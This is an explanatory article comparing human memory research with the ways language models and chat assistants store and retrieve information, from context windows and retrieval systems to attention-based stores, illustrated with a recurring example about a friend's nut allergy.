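# Long-Term Memory in Language Models: Its Resemblance to Human Memory and Its Effects on Capability and Oversight

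## What does "memory" mean for a person and for a language model?

A large language model is a program that takes text and computes how likely each possible next fragment (a token) is to follow. A chat assistant runs such a model repeatedly to write its replies one token at a time. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that its developers set during training and that ordinary use does not change. A model answering on Tuesday therefore has no information from Monday's conversation unless another part of the product kept a record. "Long-term memory" usually refers to mechanisms that keep such records or otherwise carry information between sessions or between distant parts of a text.

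Engineers took most of their vocabulary for these mechanisms from psychology and neuroscience, where the words already had fairly exact meanings. A few of the words changed meaning when engineers adopted them, which causes a surprising amount of confusion.

### Kinds of memory in people

Much of the modern classification of memory goes back to one patient. In 1953 a surgeon treated Henry Molaison's epilepsy by removing part of the medial temporal lobe (the inner side of the temporal lobe) from both halves of his brain, including about half of the hippocampus. Molaison, known in the literature as H.M., kept his intelligence and perception but could form almost no new memories of facts or events, a condition called anterograde amnesia. *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Human Memory Since H.M.* (Squire and Wixted, 2011) reviews the half-century of research that followed.

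H.M. kept his working memory, the ability to hold a small amount of material in mind while using it. He could retain a three-digit number for 15 minutes by repeating it to himself, though he forgot the whole task once something distracted him. His working memory was limited more by capacity than by time. In one experiment, participants heard a string of digits until they could repeat it correctly, then moved on to a string one digit longer. Healthy people eventually reached 20 digits. H.M. repeated six digits on the first attempt but never managed seven, even after hearing the same string 25 times.

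Declarative memory, one of the two main branches of long-term memory, covers what a person can bring to mind and state. It divides into semantic and episodic memory. Semantic memory holds general facts, such as that Lisbon is in Portugal, without regard to when or where the person learned them. Episodic memory holds particular past events with their place and time, such as the afternoon you arrived in Lisbon. Some psychologists, following Endel Tulving, count a memory as episodic only if the person also consciously relives the event.

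The other branch, nondeclarative memory, includes procedural memory for skills, along with habits and simple conditioning. H.M. learned to draw while looking in a mirror, and improved over several days without remembering that he had practised before. According to Squire and Wixted, a nondeclarative memory shows only in performance and, unlike a declarative memory, cannot be true or false. Nondeclarative memory can also be rigid. Profoundly amnesic patients needed more than 1,000 trials to learn which object to choose in each of eight pairs, while healthy people needed fewer than 80, and the patients' accuracy collapsed when the experimenters changed the task's format.

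A second set of terms describes what happens to a memory over time. *From Human Memory to AI Memory* (Wu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of both fields, distinguishes encoding, storage and retrieval. Suppose Tomás hears his friend Ana say at dinner that she is allergic to nuts. Encoding turns what he hears into a form his brain can keep, storage keeps it, and retrieval brings it back when he needs it, perhaps because he sees a walnut cake in a bakery window. The distinction matters because the failures differ. Tomás may not have been listening at dinner, or he may know about the allergy but fail to think of it in the bakery. After encoding, a slow process in the brain called consolidation gives the memory a lasting form. Years later, he may have forgotten the dinner, an episodic memory, but kept the fact about the allergy, a semantic memory formed from it.

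Recalling a memory can also change it. The memory can become unstable for a while, and the brain has to stabilise it again. During this process, called reconsolidation, new information or emotion can strengthen, weaken or distort the memory, according to Wu and colleagues. If Tomás recalls the dinner while another guest insists that Ana said "shellfish", he may come to remember her saying it. Reading a text file, by contrast, leaves it unchanged unless a program also writes to it.

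### Pointers, and two speeds of learning

Two theories about the hippocampus come up often in writing about memory for language models. The first is Teyler and DiScenna's hippocampal indexing theory. Ana's face, her voice and the taste of the food activate different patches of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. In the strict form of the theory, which *The Medial Prefrontal Cortex and Fear Memory* summarises, the hippocampus stores only the locations of the patches that were active together, not the content itself, much as a library catalogue lists where books are shelved.

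*Barcode activity in a recurrent network model of the hippocampus* describes the steps of recall. During the dinner, changes in the connections between neurons link the cells that represent the contents to a separate group of cells, the index. Later, part of the contents, such as the taste of the same dish, returns and reactivates the index, which reactivates the rest. Neuroscientists use the term "pattern completion" for this recovery of a whole from a fragment.

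Causal evidence supports indexing theory. *Engram neurons* reports that when experimenters silenced hippocampal neurons that had taken part in learning, the matching cortical neurons reactivated less and recall got worse. The competing cognitive map theory holds that the hippocampus is primarily a stable map of external space. In *The Hippocampal Engram as a Memory Index*, Tanaka and McHugh (2018) argue for combining the two theories. It remains unclear whether the index survives once a memory has consolidated.

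The second theory, complementary learning systems, starts from a weakness in neural networks. A network that represents many things with overlapping sets of units is good at extracting general patterns. But if it learns one new item quickly, the change in its connections can erase older items, which is called catastrophic interference. Learning slowly and mixing new examples with old ones avoids this, but that method doesn't work when an animal has to remember something that happened only once.

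McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, proposed that the brain has a fast learning system and a slow one. The hippocampus stores a single event quickly and keeps it apart from similar events (pattern separation). It then reinstates the event in the neocortex many times, and the neocortical connections change a little each time. On this account, remote memories consist of these accumulated changes. This fits H.M. rather well, since he had lost much of his hippocampus but could still recognise faces that had become famous in the decades before his operation as well as healthy people of his age could.

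Fast and slow learning are not divided neatly between the hippocampus and the neocortex. People pick up regularities within minutes, which is too fast for a slow-learning neocortex, and Singh and Schapiro (2026), in *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus*, argue that the hippocampus does both kinds of learning. In their model, one pathway keeps episodes separate, while another learns more gradually and lets similar experiences overlap. In two studies, amnesic patients scored at or near chance when asked about regularities in streams of shapes, sounds or scenes. This supports the idea that the hippocampus contributes to learning regularities, but the patients were tested after the learning, so they may have learned the patterns and then lost them.

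### Four places where a model holds information

For models, it is useful to classify memory by where the information is stored. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) distinguishes parametric, contextual and external memory. The key–value cache needs its own row because it holds the same material as the context window in a very different form.

| Place | What it holds | How long it lasts | Who can change it |
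|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric knowledge (the weights) | A lossy compression of the training data | Until someone trains or edits the model again | The developer, or anyone with a copy of the weights |
| Context window | The text the model can attend to now: instructions, conversation, retrieved documents | Until the session ends or the text no longer fits | The user, the developer, and any software that inserts text |
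| Key–value cache | Internal vectors that the model computed from that text | As long as the serving software keeps it, usually not much beyond the session | Whoever runs that software |
| External memory | Notes, user profiles, logs, documents | Until someone revises or deletes it | The provider, often the user, and in some products the model through a tool |

Now suppose Tomás is planning a dinner with a chat assistant. Before he types anything, the model's weights already contain a good deal of information about nut allergies, including the fact that marzipan contains almonds, but nothing about Ana, a private person who does not appear in the training data. When he types "Ana is allergic to nuts", the sentence enters the context window, and from then on the model can take it into account in suggesting a menu.

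The model does not reread the sentence from scratch for every token it writes. When it first processes the text, each of its attention layers computes two vectors for every token $i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. For each new token the layer computes a query $q$, compares it with all the keys so far, and mixes the values in proportion to the match:

$$\text{output} = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

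Here $d$ is the length of a key. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the serving software saves them in the key–value cache. Ana's allergy is now also in the cache, spread over the vectors for several tokens in a form Tomás can't read. If the operator deletes the cache, the model can compute it again from the text. Researchers also describe some layers in the weights as "key–value memories", but those keys and values come from training and are the same in every conversation.

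The product may also save a line such as "Ana (friend): nut allergy" in a profile. A week later, Tomás opens a new session and asks for a birthday cake recipe. The old context window is gone and the weights haven't changed, so only the saved line carries information over from the earlier session. It has no effect until software retrieves it and copies it into the new context window. If he writes only "a cake for a friend", the search may miss the line, a retrieval failure like the one in the bakery example. He then gets a recipe with hazelnuts even though the allergy is still recorded in his profile.

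The fact enters the weights only if the developer trains the model further on it or edits the weights directly. Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, note that a weight edit persists but nobody can yet guarantee it won't affect the model's other knowledge. A line in a profile is legible memory because Tomás can read it. Vectors and weights are opaque, so people can learn what they hold only by testing the model or analysing its internals.

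Many writers apply terms from human memory to these four places. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026) likens the weights to the neocortex and a searchable external store to the hippocampus. Salehjahromi and colleagues object that a component is not an artificial hippocampus just because it takes part in retrieval. The terms can also mislead. Jia and colleagues use "implicit memory" for everything in the weights, including facts about the world that a psychologist would call explicit, or declarative, memory if a person could state them. The term "parametric knowledge" avoids this confusion.

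### The comparison with amnesia

The most popular analogy compares a plain model, one with no added memory, to a person with anterograde amnesia. *TransformerFAM* (2024), which proposes a new model architecture, cites the film *Memento*, whose hero forgets everything after ten minutes and tattoos the important facts on his body. The paper attributes the model's forgetting to its limited attention window, so the loss can occur in the middle of one long text. *Are we in a continual learning overhang*, a post on the forum LessWrong, instead attributes it to the lack of any pathway from the knowledge in a model's context to the knowledge in its weights. A larger window would help with the first problem but not the second, because the window empties when the session ends, whatever its size.

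The analogy between H.M. and a language model roughly holds. H.M. had old knowledge and a working memory, but very little passed from working memory into lasting knowledge. Even the sharp drop in his recall between six and seven digits has a counterpart, since a model can use only the text that fits in its context window.

However, the comparison with H.M. is misleading about learning. H.M. got better at mirror drawing from day to day. A plain model may pick up a procedure from examples in its context window, but it starts the next session from the same weights, with neither the skill nor any memory of the examples. Within a session, though, its context window can hold hundreds of pages, far more than H.M. could keep in mind, and a distraction does not erase them.

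The analogy also wrongly implies that a model has a past of its own to remember. In early formal tests, H.M. gave well-formed accounts of events from his life up to the age of 16. A model is trained on plenty of text about events, but Salehjahromi and colleagues hold that language models have no "lived episodic memory", a term they reserve for memory of events that someone personally experienced. What the weights contain is probably closer to H.M.'s childhood memories by the age of 76, which had reportedly become fact-like, with no event that he could place in a specific time and location.

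### Two popular errors

Lin describes two mistakes that people who use chat assistants tend to make. One is believing that the assistant learns from every chat. It can seem to, because the model adapts to what is in its context window and the product may bring back saved notes later, but neither process changes the weights. If the provider keeps its logs, it may later train another model on them under its data policy, but that is a separate training run and does not change the model Tomás is talking to as he types.

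A language model is "stateless" in the sense that its weights do not change during ordinary use, but an assistant built on it can still remember things. It can use the conversation in its context window and, if the product has a memory store, information saved there.

Official guidance also blurs these distinctions. The American Psychological Association warns authors that the organisation running a generative AI system will probably have access to whatever they enter. Lin objects that this treats products with very different rules on storage, logging and reuse as a single risk, and suggests that users ask where a given product keeps their information, who can access it and for how long. For Tomás, a sentence about Ana's allergy could be in a chat log, a saved profile and a future training set at once, and deleting it from the profile might not remove it from the other two.

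## How does a model keep written memories outside itself?

For the line "Ana (friend): nut allergy" to help Tomás a week later, software has to write it, keep it in order among his other notes, and copy it into the context window at the right moment. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes this as a loop of writing, managing and reading, and gives two equations for it:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta\big(x_t,\ R(M_t, x_t),\ g_t\big) \qquad\qquad M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

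At step $t$ the agent receives an input $x_t$, such as a request for a cake recipe. The reading function $R$ picks some notes from the store $M_t$. The model $\pi_\theta$ then produces a reply or action $a_t$ from the input, those notes and its current goals $g_t$. Afterwards $U$ updates the store using any outside feedback $o_t$, such as a tool's error message, and any reward signal $r_t$. Since the weights $\theta$ stay fixed, whatever the agent carries into the next session is in $M$.

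### Writing and managing

In the simplest case, a system saves a memory when a user asks it to, as when Tomás types "remember that Ana can't eat nuts". Many systems also save memories without being asked. According to *LYCHEEMEMORY V2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Mem0, a popular open-source memory package, calls a language model after every exchange to extract facts. Other systems save memories when a topic ends, when the context window is nearly full, or in a background job after the conversation is over.

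What they write varies as well:

| Form | What Tomás's store might hold | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Raw transcript | The whole dinner-planning chat, word for word | Long, and full of phrases like "she" and "next Friday" that are unclear out of context |
| Summary | "Tomás planned a dinner for six and asked about desserts" | Leaves out details, in this case the allergy |
| Fact | "Ana (friend): nut allergy" | Loses the occasion, unless the record also has a date and a source |
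| Skill | A tested script that scales a recipe to the number of guests | Helps only when a similar task comes up again |

Skills are the least familiar of these. Du's example is Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft. It saves each working routine as a small JavaScript program, with a plain English description so it can find the program later.

Managing is everything that happens to a note between writing and reading. Software may merge duplicates, delete old entries or deal with contradictions. Suppose Ana sees a doctor and learns that only peanuts are a problem. Mem0 would update the old fact. Graphiti, a memory system that stores facts as a graph, records the dates when each fact became true and stopped being true, so it can still answer a question about what Tomás should have cooked last year. A-MEM, a research system from 2025, rewrites the descriptions of old notes when a related note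 arrives. This is a little like reconsolidation in people, and it can damage notes that were correct.

The three-part loop leaves out steps that matter once an agent acts on its notes. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) add validation before a note takes effect, and auditing and rollback afterwards. They coded 435 works and found that researchers had focused more on accumulating and retrieving information than on governing it or undoing mistakes.

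### Choosing a few notes to read

Most external memories rely on some version of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a method from 2020 that paired a text generator with a search over documents. When software saves a note, it also computes an embedding $m$ of the note. When Tomás asks a question, the software computes an embedding $q$ of the question and compares it with every note, usually by cosine similarity:

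$$\cos(q, m) = \frac{q \cdot m}{\lVert q \rVert\, \lVert m \rVert}$$

The system then pastes the closest few notes into the context window, and the model writes its answer with those notes as part of its input. Early systems searched encyclopedia articles and similar documents. An agent's memory works the same way, but the documents are records of its own past interactions.

A search for the notes most similar to a question can miss the useful one. In Du's example, a user asks "Why did that crash?" and the agent needs the crash log from two sessions ago, which may look nothing like the question. Possible remedies are to have a model rewrite the question before the search, or to add keyword search, which is better at finding exact names. Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko (2026), in *Beyond Memory Leaderboards*, compared eight memory and retrieval systems on questions about scientific papers.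 On one of their two collections, which was full of distinctive model names and settings, adding keyword search to embedding search helped more than any other change they measured.

The size of each stored item also affects what a search returns. A search over single sentences can find the exact words but may miss the steps around them, while a search over whole sessions returns the relevant sentence along with pages of other text.

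### Generative Agents: a score for every memory

Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, built a simulated town with 25 characters, all run by the model behind ChatGPT at the time. A lot of later work on agent memory starts from their design. Each character has a "memory stream", a list of short descriptions such as "Maria Lopez is studying for a Chemistry test while drinking coffee". The software stores each description with the time it was created and the time it was last retrieved.

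Before a character acts, the software scores every entry:

$$\text{score} = \text{recency} + \text{importance} + \text{relevance}$$

- Recency starts high and shrinks by a factor of 0.995 for every hour of game time since the last retrieval, so it halves in a little under six days. A memory that the character often uses stays recent.
- Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gives when the entry is created. Cleaning a room got 2, and asking a crush out on a date got 8.
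- Relevance is the cosine similarity between the entry and the current situation.

The software rescales each term so that its lowest value among the memories becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. It then adds the terms with equal weights and puts as many of the highest-scoring memories as will fit into the context window.

Suppose Tomás's assistant used this rule, and he asks for a dessert for Ana. The store holds three memories:

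| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score with equal weights | Score with recency tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: this morning's chat about train times | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| B: Ana's nut allergy | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| C: a chat last week about party music | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The allergy ranks first when the weights are equal, but last when the weight on recency is tripled. If there is room for only one memory, the model then receives the train times instead. In this example, the allergy loses first place as soon as the weight on recency goes above 2. The stored notes are the same throughout, and Tomás could inspect every one without finding an error.

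The example also favors the rule, because an allergy that somebody mentions in passing might well get only a 3 for importance. The model rates importance once, before anyone knows the later question, and the prompt asks how "poignant" the memory is, with a break-up or a college acceptance at the top of the scale. The rescaling also stretches tiny differences in age over the full range from 0 to 1, even if all the memories are from the same hour.

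Park and colleagues added a second kind of entry, the reflection. When the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, the software shows the model the latest 100 entries and asks for the three most salient questions that could be answered from them. It retrieves memories for each question, asks the model for general insights that cite the supporting entries, and saves the insights in the same stream. This is consolidation in the agent sense, in which new notes are made from existing ones. In one case, a character named Klaus had to name the person he would most like to spend an hour with. Given only raw observations, the model chose a dormitory neighbour whom Klaus met constantly but hardly knew, but when it also had reflections, it chose Maria, who shared his interest in research.

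The most common errors in the town were failing to retrieve a relevant memory, inventing embellishments, and speaking too formally. The simulation that Park and colleagues evaluated lasted only two days of game time, although Du credits the system with months of coherent social behaviour.

The full architecture is now a historical starting point. According to Sheverev and colleagues, most retrieval-based memories still use a form of its scoring rule, and later designs mostly refine or replace one of the rule's terms. *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026) still used weighted retrieval with importance scores from a language model.

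### MemGPT: the model moves its own notes

In Generative Agents, fixed rules determine what the model sees. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) has the model control this instead. Its design is based on operating systems, which move data between a computer's small, fast memory and its large, slow disk so that programs can use more data than the fast memory holds. In MemGPT, the context window takes the place of the fast memory.

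The window has three parts. One holds fixed instructions, including a description of the memory system. Another, the "working context", is a notepad of limited size that only the model's commands can change. The rest is a queue of recent messages, which begins with a summary of older ones. Two stores are outside the window. The software automatically saves every message in "recall storage", and "archival storage" holds any other text the model saves.

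In a long chat with Tomás, the software inserts a warning into the queue when the text fills about 70% of the window. The model can respond with a command to save "Ana: nut allergy" to the notepad or to archival storage. The command is only text that the model generates, and a separate program checks it, runs it, and puts the result or an error message back into the window. When the window is full, the software removes a batch of messages, perhaps half the window, and has the model write a new summary from the old summary and the removed messages.

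The removed messages remain in recall storage. If Tomás mentions Ana again a month later, the model can search for her name and read the results a page at a time, so they don't overflow the window. It can also request another run before replying, which lets it search again. But all of this depends on the model issuing the right command.

Small windows were a serious problem when Packer and colleagues wrote. At its release, GPT-4 could hold about 140 short messages. Some windows now reach one or two million tokens, but Sheverev and colleagues argue that even with windows this large, agents still need a separate memory. Models tend to miss information in the middle of a long text, and processing the entire history at every turn takes time and money. A long log also doesn't show which of two conflicting entries is current, for example after a user moves from Berlin to Lisbon.

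MemGPT became a product named Letta. Other successors keep the commands but train the model to use them. Memory-R1 (2025) uses reinforcement learning to teach the model when to add, update or delete a note and when to leave the store alone. The model is rewarded when it later answers questions correctly, and the training needed only about 152 question–answer pairs. Du reports that another trained system, Agentic Memory (2026), learned to summarise before its window was full, without waiting for a warning. Du notes that fixed rules remain easier to predict and debug, which seems a fair reason to keep some.

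### HippoRAG: following links between facts

Both designs so far check notes one at a time, which fails when the answer depends on two notes that have little in common. Suppose Tomás's store contains "Marta is Ana's sister" and "Ana is allergic to nuts", and he asks, "What can I bake for Marta's sister?" A similarity search will probably find the note about Marta but may miss the one about nuts, which mentions neither Marta nor baking.

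*HippoRAG* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2024) bases its solution on hippocampal indexing theory and uses a graph as the index. A language model extracts facts from each passage as triples, such as (Ana, allergic to, nuts). The people and things become nodes, and the relations become links. The software also links phrases whose embeddings are very similar, so that "nut allergy" and "allergic to nuts" don't end up in separate parts of the graph.

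For a new question, the language model extracts the named entities, here only "Marta", and the software finds the matching node. It then runs an algorithm known as Personalized PageRank. The easiest way to picture it is a walker who moves along random links but regularly jumps back to the starting node. *Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations* (2025) describes the result as the long-run probability of finding the walker at each node. With a one-half chance of jumping back at each step, the setting in HippoRAG, the probabilities $p$ satisfy

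$$p = \tfrac{1}{2}\,s + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p\,T$$

where $s$ puts all the starting probability on the entities in the question, and $T$ contains the probabilities of moving from each node to its neighbours. A passage's score is the sum of the probabilities of the phrases in it, each counted as often as it appears there.

In Tomás's small graph, Marta is linked to Ana, and Ana is linked to nuts. If the walker can follow links in both directions, the equation gives 7/12 for Marta, 4/12 for Ana and 1/12 for nuts. The note about the sisters scores 7/12 + 4/12 = 11/12, and the note about the allergy scores 4/12 + 1/12 = 5/12. A note about Tomás's dentist, which has no link to any of the three, scores 0. A single search therefore ranks the allergy note second, even though the question didn't name Ana.

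Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues illustrate the method with a search for a Stanford professor who studies Alzheimer's disease, when no passage mentions both Stanford and Alzheimer's. The walker starts from the nodes for those two terms, and people linked to both tend to collect the most probability. The software also gives more weight to entities that appear in few passages, since a rare name narrows the search more than a common one.

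HippoRAG reduced both passages and questions to entities and lost much of the context, which its developers later called a critical flaw. On simple factual questions, it did worse than ordinary RAG with a strong embedding model. In *From RAG to Memory*, Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues (2025) replaced it with HippoRAG 2, which adds the passages to the graph as nodes and compares the whole question with the stored triples. A language model then discards irrelevant triples, and if none are left, the system falls back on ordinary embedding search.

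Graph memories are only as good as the extraction step. If the model that reads the passages misses the link between Marta and Ana, the walker can't cross it. These systems are also easy to overrate. Graphiti won one of the comparisons by Sheverev and colleagues, but much of its advantage came from returning up to 2.6 million characters of text per question. When they held every system to about 30,000 characters, its graph output scored 5.27 out of 10, against 7.25 for simple RAG.

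### LycheeMemory V2: storing a conversation in segments

A newer concern is how much computation it takes to write memories. A system that calls a language model after every exchange makes thousands of calls over a year of chats, most of them before the topic is finished. LycheeMemory V2, which Li and colleagues published in 2026, waits until a topic seems to be over and then processes the whole segment in one call.

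To detect the end of a topic it compares embeddings, which is cheap. For each new exchange with embedding $e_t$ it computes a "surprise" score,

$$s_t = 1 - \max\big(\text{sim}(e_t, c),\ \text{sim}(e_t, h)\big)$$

where $c$ is the average embedding of the current segment and $h$ is the embedding of the previous exchange. If Tomás moves from desserts to wine, the new exchange might have a similarity of 0.5 to the segment and 0.8 to the previous exchange, so the surprise is only 0.2. If he then asks about his tax return, both similarities might be near 0.2, and the surprise jumps to 0.8. The software combines this score with three other signals: how much less coherent the segment would become, how long it is, and how many exchanges it contains. Above a threshold it closes the segment, and it also does so at a fixed maximum length.

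The language model then turns the segment into separate records, such as facts, preferences, events and procedures. It replaces "she" with "Ana" and "next Friday" with a date while the surrounding conversation is still available. Each record links to the original exchanges, which the system also stores. The system then indexes the records by person, topic, date and segment without calling the model again.

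When Tomás asks a question, one call to the model produces a search plan. For "What did Ana say about food before her birthday?", the plan might include a search for Ana and a filter on dates. Ordinary software then searches the records, the indexes and the raw exchanges, and merges the ranked lists so that items near the top of several lists tend to rank higher. The system doesn't overwrite old records. If two conflict, the prompt instructs the model to prefer the most recent supported information.

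Li and colleagues tested which parts of the design mattered, using GPT-4.1-Mini, a small and now rather old model. Writing after every exchange took about four times as many tokens as writing by segment. Cutting the conversation into fixed blocks took slightly fewer tokens than writing by segment, but lowered accuracy by almost 7 percentage points. Replacing the detailed records with summaries lowered it by more than 8. These are the developers' own results on a single benchmark, but they suggest that where a system cuts a conversation can matter as well as what it keeps.

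### What current products store

The main chat assistants combine saved notes with access to old conversations. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes two settings for ChatGPT. One uses saved memories, which are details the user has explicitly asked it to remember, such as a name or a dietary preference. The other lets ChatGPT draw on past chats, but OpenAI warns that it won't remember every detail and recommends a saved memory for anything it should always keep in mind.

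Besides these two sources, OpenAI's memory FAQ lists a memory summary, files in the user's library and connected apps. A background process OpenAI calls "dreaming" picks out useful information from past chats, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. The Decoder reports that users can read the resulting summary by topic and correct individual entries.

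Anthropic's Claude at first relied on search alone to recall past chats. Willison, a software developer, found that every conversation in this earlier version began with no information about the user. The model could search old conversations for a topic or list recent ones, and it worked from their raw text. Engadget's *Claude can now reference past chats, if you want it to* reported that Claude searched only when the user asked, while ChatGPT drew on past chats by default. Google's Gemini could also recall earlier conversations.

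Anthropic says Claude now generates a memory from a user's chats as well as searching past conversations, and that this memory is on by default for individual accounts. A guide from Syracuse University describes the version that reached all users in March 2026 as a running summary. Anthropic has since introduced a newer version, and its help pages call the older one "legacy". Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, from August 2026, says that users who allow Claude to remember sensitive topics see a notice each time it saves something about one. This suggests that Claude saves individual memories during the conversation, which is closer to MemGPT than to a periodic summary. Claude does not store some information at all, such as government ID numbers and immigration status.

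Coding agents often use something simpler, a text file stored with the project. The best-known example is CLAUDE.md, which Anthropic's coding agent loads into the context window at the start of a session. Such a file might record how to run the tests, or which fix broke the program last week. People can write these files by hand, and an agent with permission to edit files can change them too. Sheverev and colleagues trace them to MemGPT's principle that an agent should manage its own memory. These files are among the most legible forms of memory, because a programmer can open one, see what the agent will read in its next session, and delete a line.

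## How can memory be built into a model's attention or weights?

A model has to process a text file such as CLAUDE.md again in every session, and the file holds only what somebody wrote down. Two families of designs instead store information in the form the model computes with. One saves the keys and values of earlier tokens so that attention can search them. The other changes some of the model's weights as the model reads.

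### Letting attention search a larger store

In an ordinary model, each new token attends to every earlier token in the context window, so the computation per token grows with the text. In *Memorizing Transformers*, Wu, Rabe and colleagues (2022) kept the window short and moved older keys and values to a separate store. Their 12-layer model read long documents in 512-token pieces. After each piece, the software added the keys and values from one upper layer, usually the ninth, to the store. For every later token, that layer attended to both the recent text and the 32 stored key-value pairs whose keys best matched the token's query.

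A layer contains several attention heads, units that work side by side. Each head mixes the two results with a gate:

$$V = g\,V_m + (1-g)\,V_c, \qquad g = \frac{1}{1+e^{-b}}$$

Here $V_m$ is the result from the store, $V_c$ is the result from the recent text, and $b$ is a number the head learns in training. When $b = 0$, the two results get equal weight, and when $b = 2$, the result from the store gets 88% of the weight. Most heads came to rely almost entirely on the store.

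This is a bit like the embedding search through Tomás's notes, except that it runs for every token and returns vectors instead of sentences. The store keeps the original vectors, not a summary, so the model can retrieve an exact definition. In a collection of formal proofs, the model looked up lemma definitions that appeared much earlier in the text.

Wu, Rabe and colleagues measured the benefit by the drop in perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 10 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. On long web pages, a store of 8,192 tokens lowered perplexity from 17.20 to 14.42, and larger stores, up to 262,000 tokens in some tests, lowered it further. However, searching a store of 65,000 tokens increased the time for one training step from 0.2 seconds to 0.6 in a model of about 200 million parameters.

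The store was long-term only within one document, because the software emptied it before the next. The software also dropped the oldest pairs when the store was full. Saved vectors become less useful when the model changes, because its new queries don't match the old keys as well. This happened during training, and it would presumably happen again if a provider replaced the model in its product. Text notes avoid this problem because they work with any model.

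### EM-LLM: cutting a text into events

*Human-like Episodic Memory for Infinite Context LLMs* (Fountas, Benfeghoul et al., 2024) introduces EM-LLM, which adds a searchable store to an existing model without further training. The model always attends to the first 128 tokens and the most recent few thousand, and stores everything in between in blocks called events.

To find where an event ends, the software uses a number the model produces anyway, the probability it gave to each token before seeing it. The surprise of a token $x_t$ is the negative logarithm of that probability, and the token marks a boundary if

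$$-\log P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}) > \mu + \gamma\sigma$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of surprise over a moving window of recent tokens, and $\gamma$ sets how sensitive the test is.

Suppose Tomás has been discussing desserts, and recent surprise has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. With $\gamma = 1$, the threshold is 2.5. He then writes "By the way, my tax return is late", and the model gives "tax" a probability of 0.05. Its surprise is $-\ln 0.05 \approx 2.996$, so an event ends there. A token with a probability of 0.10 would not end the event, because its surprise is only 2.3. With $\gamma = 2$, the threshold would be 3.0, and even "tax" would fall just below it. Because the mean rises in a passage that is hard to predict throughout, the passage isn't split into single words.

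The surprising word often comes slightly late. In this example the subject really changes at "By the way". The software therefore tries every earlier position back to the previous boundary and keeps the one that best groups similar tokens together. It measures the similarity $A_{ij}$ of tokens $i$ and $j$ by multiplying their keys, and the version that gave the best results then maximises a quantity called modularity:

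$$f \propto \sum_{i,j}\left[A_{ij} - \frac{d_i d_j}{2m}\right]\delta_{ij}$$

Here $d_i$ is the sum of token $i$'s similarities to all the others, $m$ is the total similarity in the passage, and $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if both tokens are in the same event and 0 if not. The fraction is the similarity expected between the two tokens by chance. A good boundary therefore produces events whose tokens are more similar to each other than expected by chance.

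To retrieve events, the software first compares the current query with a few representative tokens from each event and picks the closest events. It then adds the events just before and after them in the original text. If a question matches the event about Ana's allergy, the software may also retrieve the list of the other guests, even though that list doesn't resemble the question. Each layer of the model searches separately and can retrieve different events.

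Fountas and colleagues compared EM-LLM with InfLLM, a similar system that cuts the text into blocks of fixed size. LongBench is a collection of tasks on long texts, such as answering questions, summarising and completing code. The scores are averages out of 100, with the best overall version of EM-LLM for each base model:

| Base model | InfLLM | EM-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 41.9 | 43.7 |
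| Llama 3 8B | 47.0 | 47.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1 | 51.3 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 34.5 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 34.2 | 34.9 |

These are small gains on small models that are now at least two years old. Some tasks improved much more. With Mistral 7B, the score for finding the passage that matches a summary rose from 64 to 84. But with Llama 3, the score on a task that involves finding numbers in long lists fell from 23.7 to 16.9.

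EM-LLM's lead over full attention, where the model reads the whole text at once, depends on four tasks. With Llama 3.1 8B, EM-LLM averaged 51.6 on LongBench, against 39.3 for full attention and 36.4 for RAG. Full attention scored between 4.5 and 19.3 on sorting questions by type, summarising chats and two kinds of code completion. Scores that low probably have more to do with the format of the prompts or answers than with memory. Without those four tasks, full attention leads by 49.0 to 47.9, and it won on five of the six question-answering tasks.

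EM-LLM also found a hidden passkey every time in texts of up to 5.1 million tokens, and the paper's abstract gives the range as 10 million. Finding a passkey in filler text is a fairly easy test, but few systems could process a text of that length. Storing the keys and values of a million tokens takes 488 gigabytes for a model with 32 layers, while the text itself would fit in a few megabytes. Most of these vectors can stay on a disk until the model needs them.

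Fountas and colleagues report that the system's event boundaries resemble those people perceive. This resemblance is separate from how well the system performs on benchmarks. They tested the store within single long inputs. In principle someone could save it and load it in another session, but their results don't show how well that would work.

### Titans: a small network that learns as it reads

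A store of keys and values grows with every token. The alternative is to keep a fixed number of weights and change them as the text goes by. *Select-TTT* (2026) traces this idea, known as "fast weights", back to the early 1990s. In its simplest form the memory is one matrix $M$. For each token the software adds the product of the value and the key, and it reads the memory by multiplying the matrix by a query:

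$$M_t = M_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad y_t = M_t q_t$$

If the keys have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, a query equal to one of them returns exactly that key's value. If the keys for "Ana" and "Anna" are similar, a query for either name returns a blend of the two values. Each additional key-value pair makes this mixing more likely because the matrix stays the same size.

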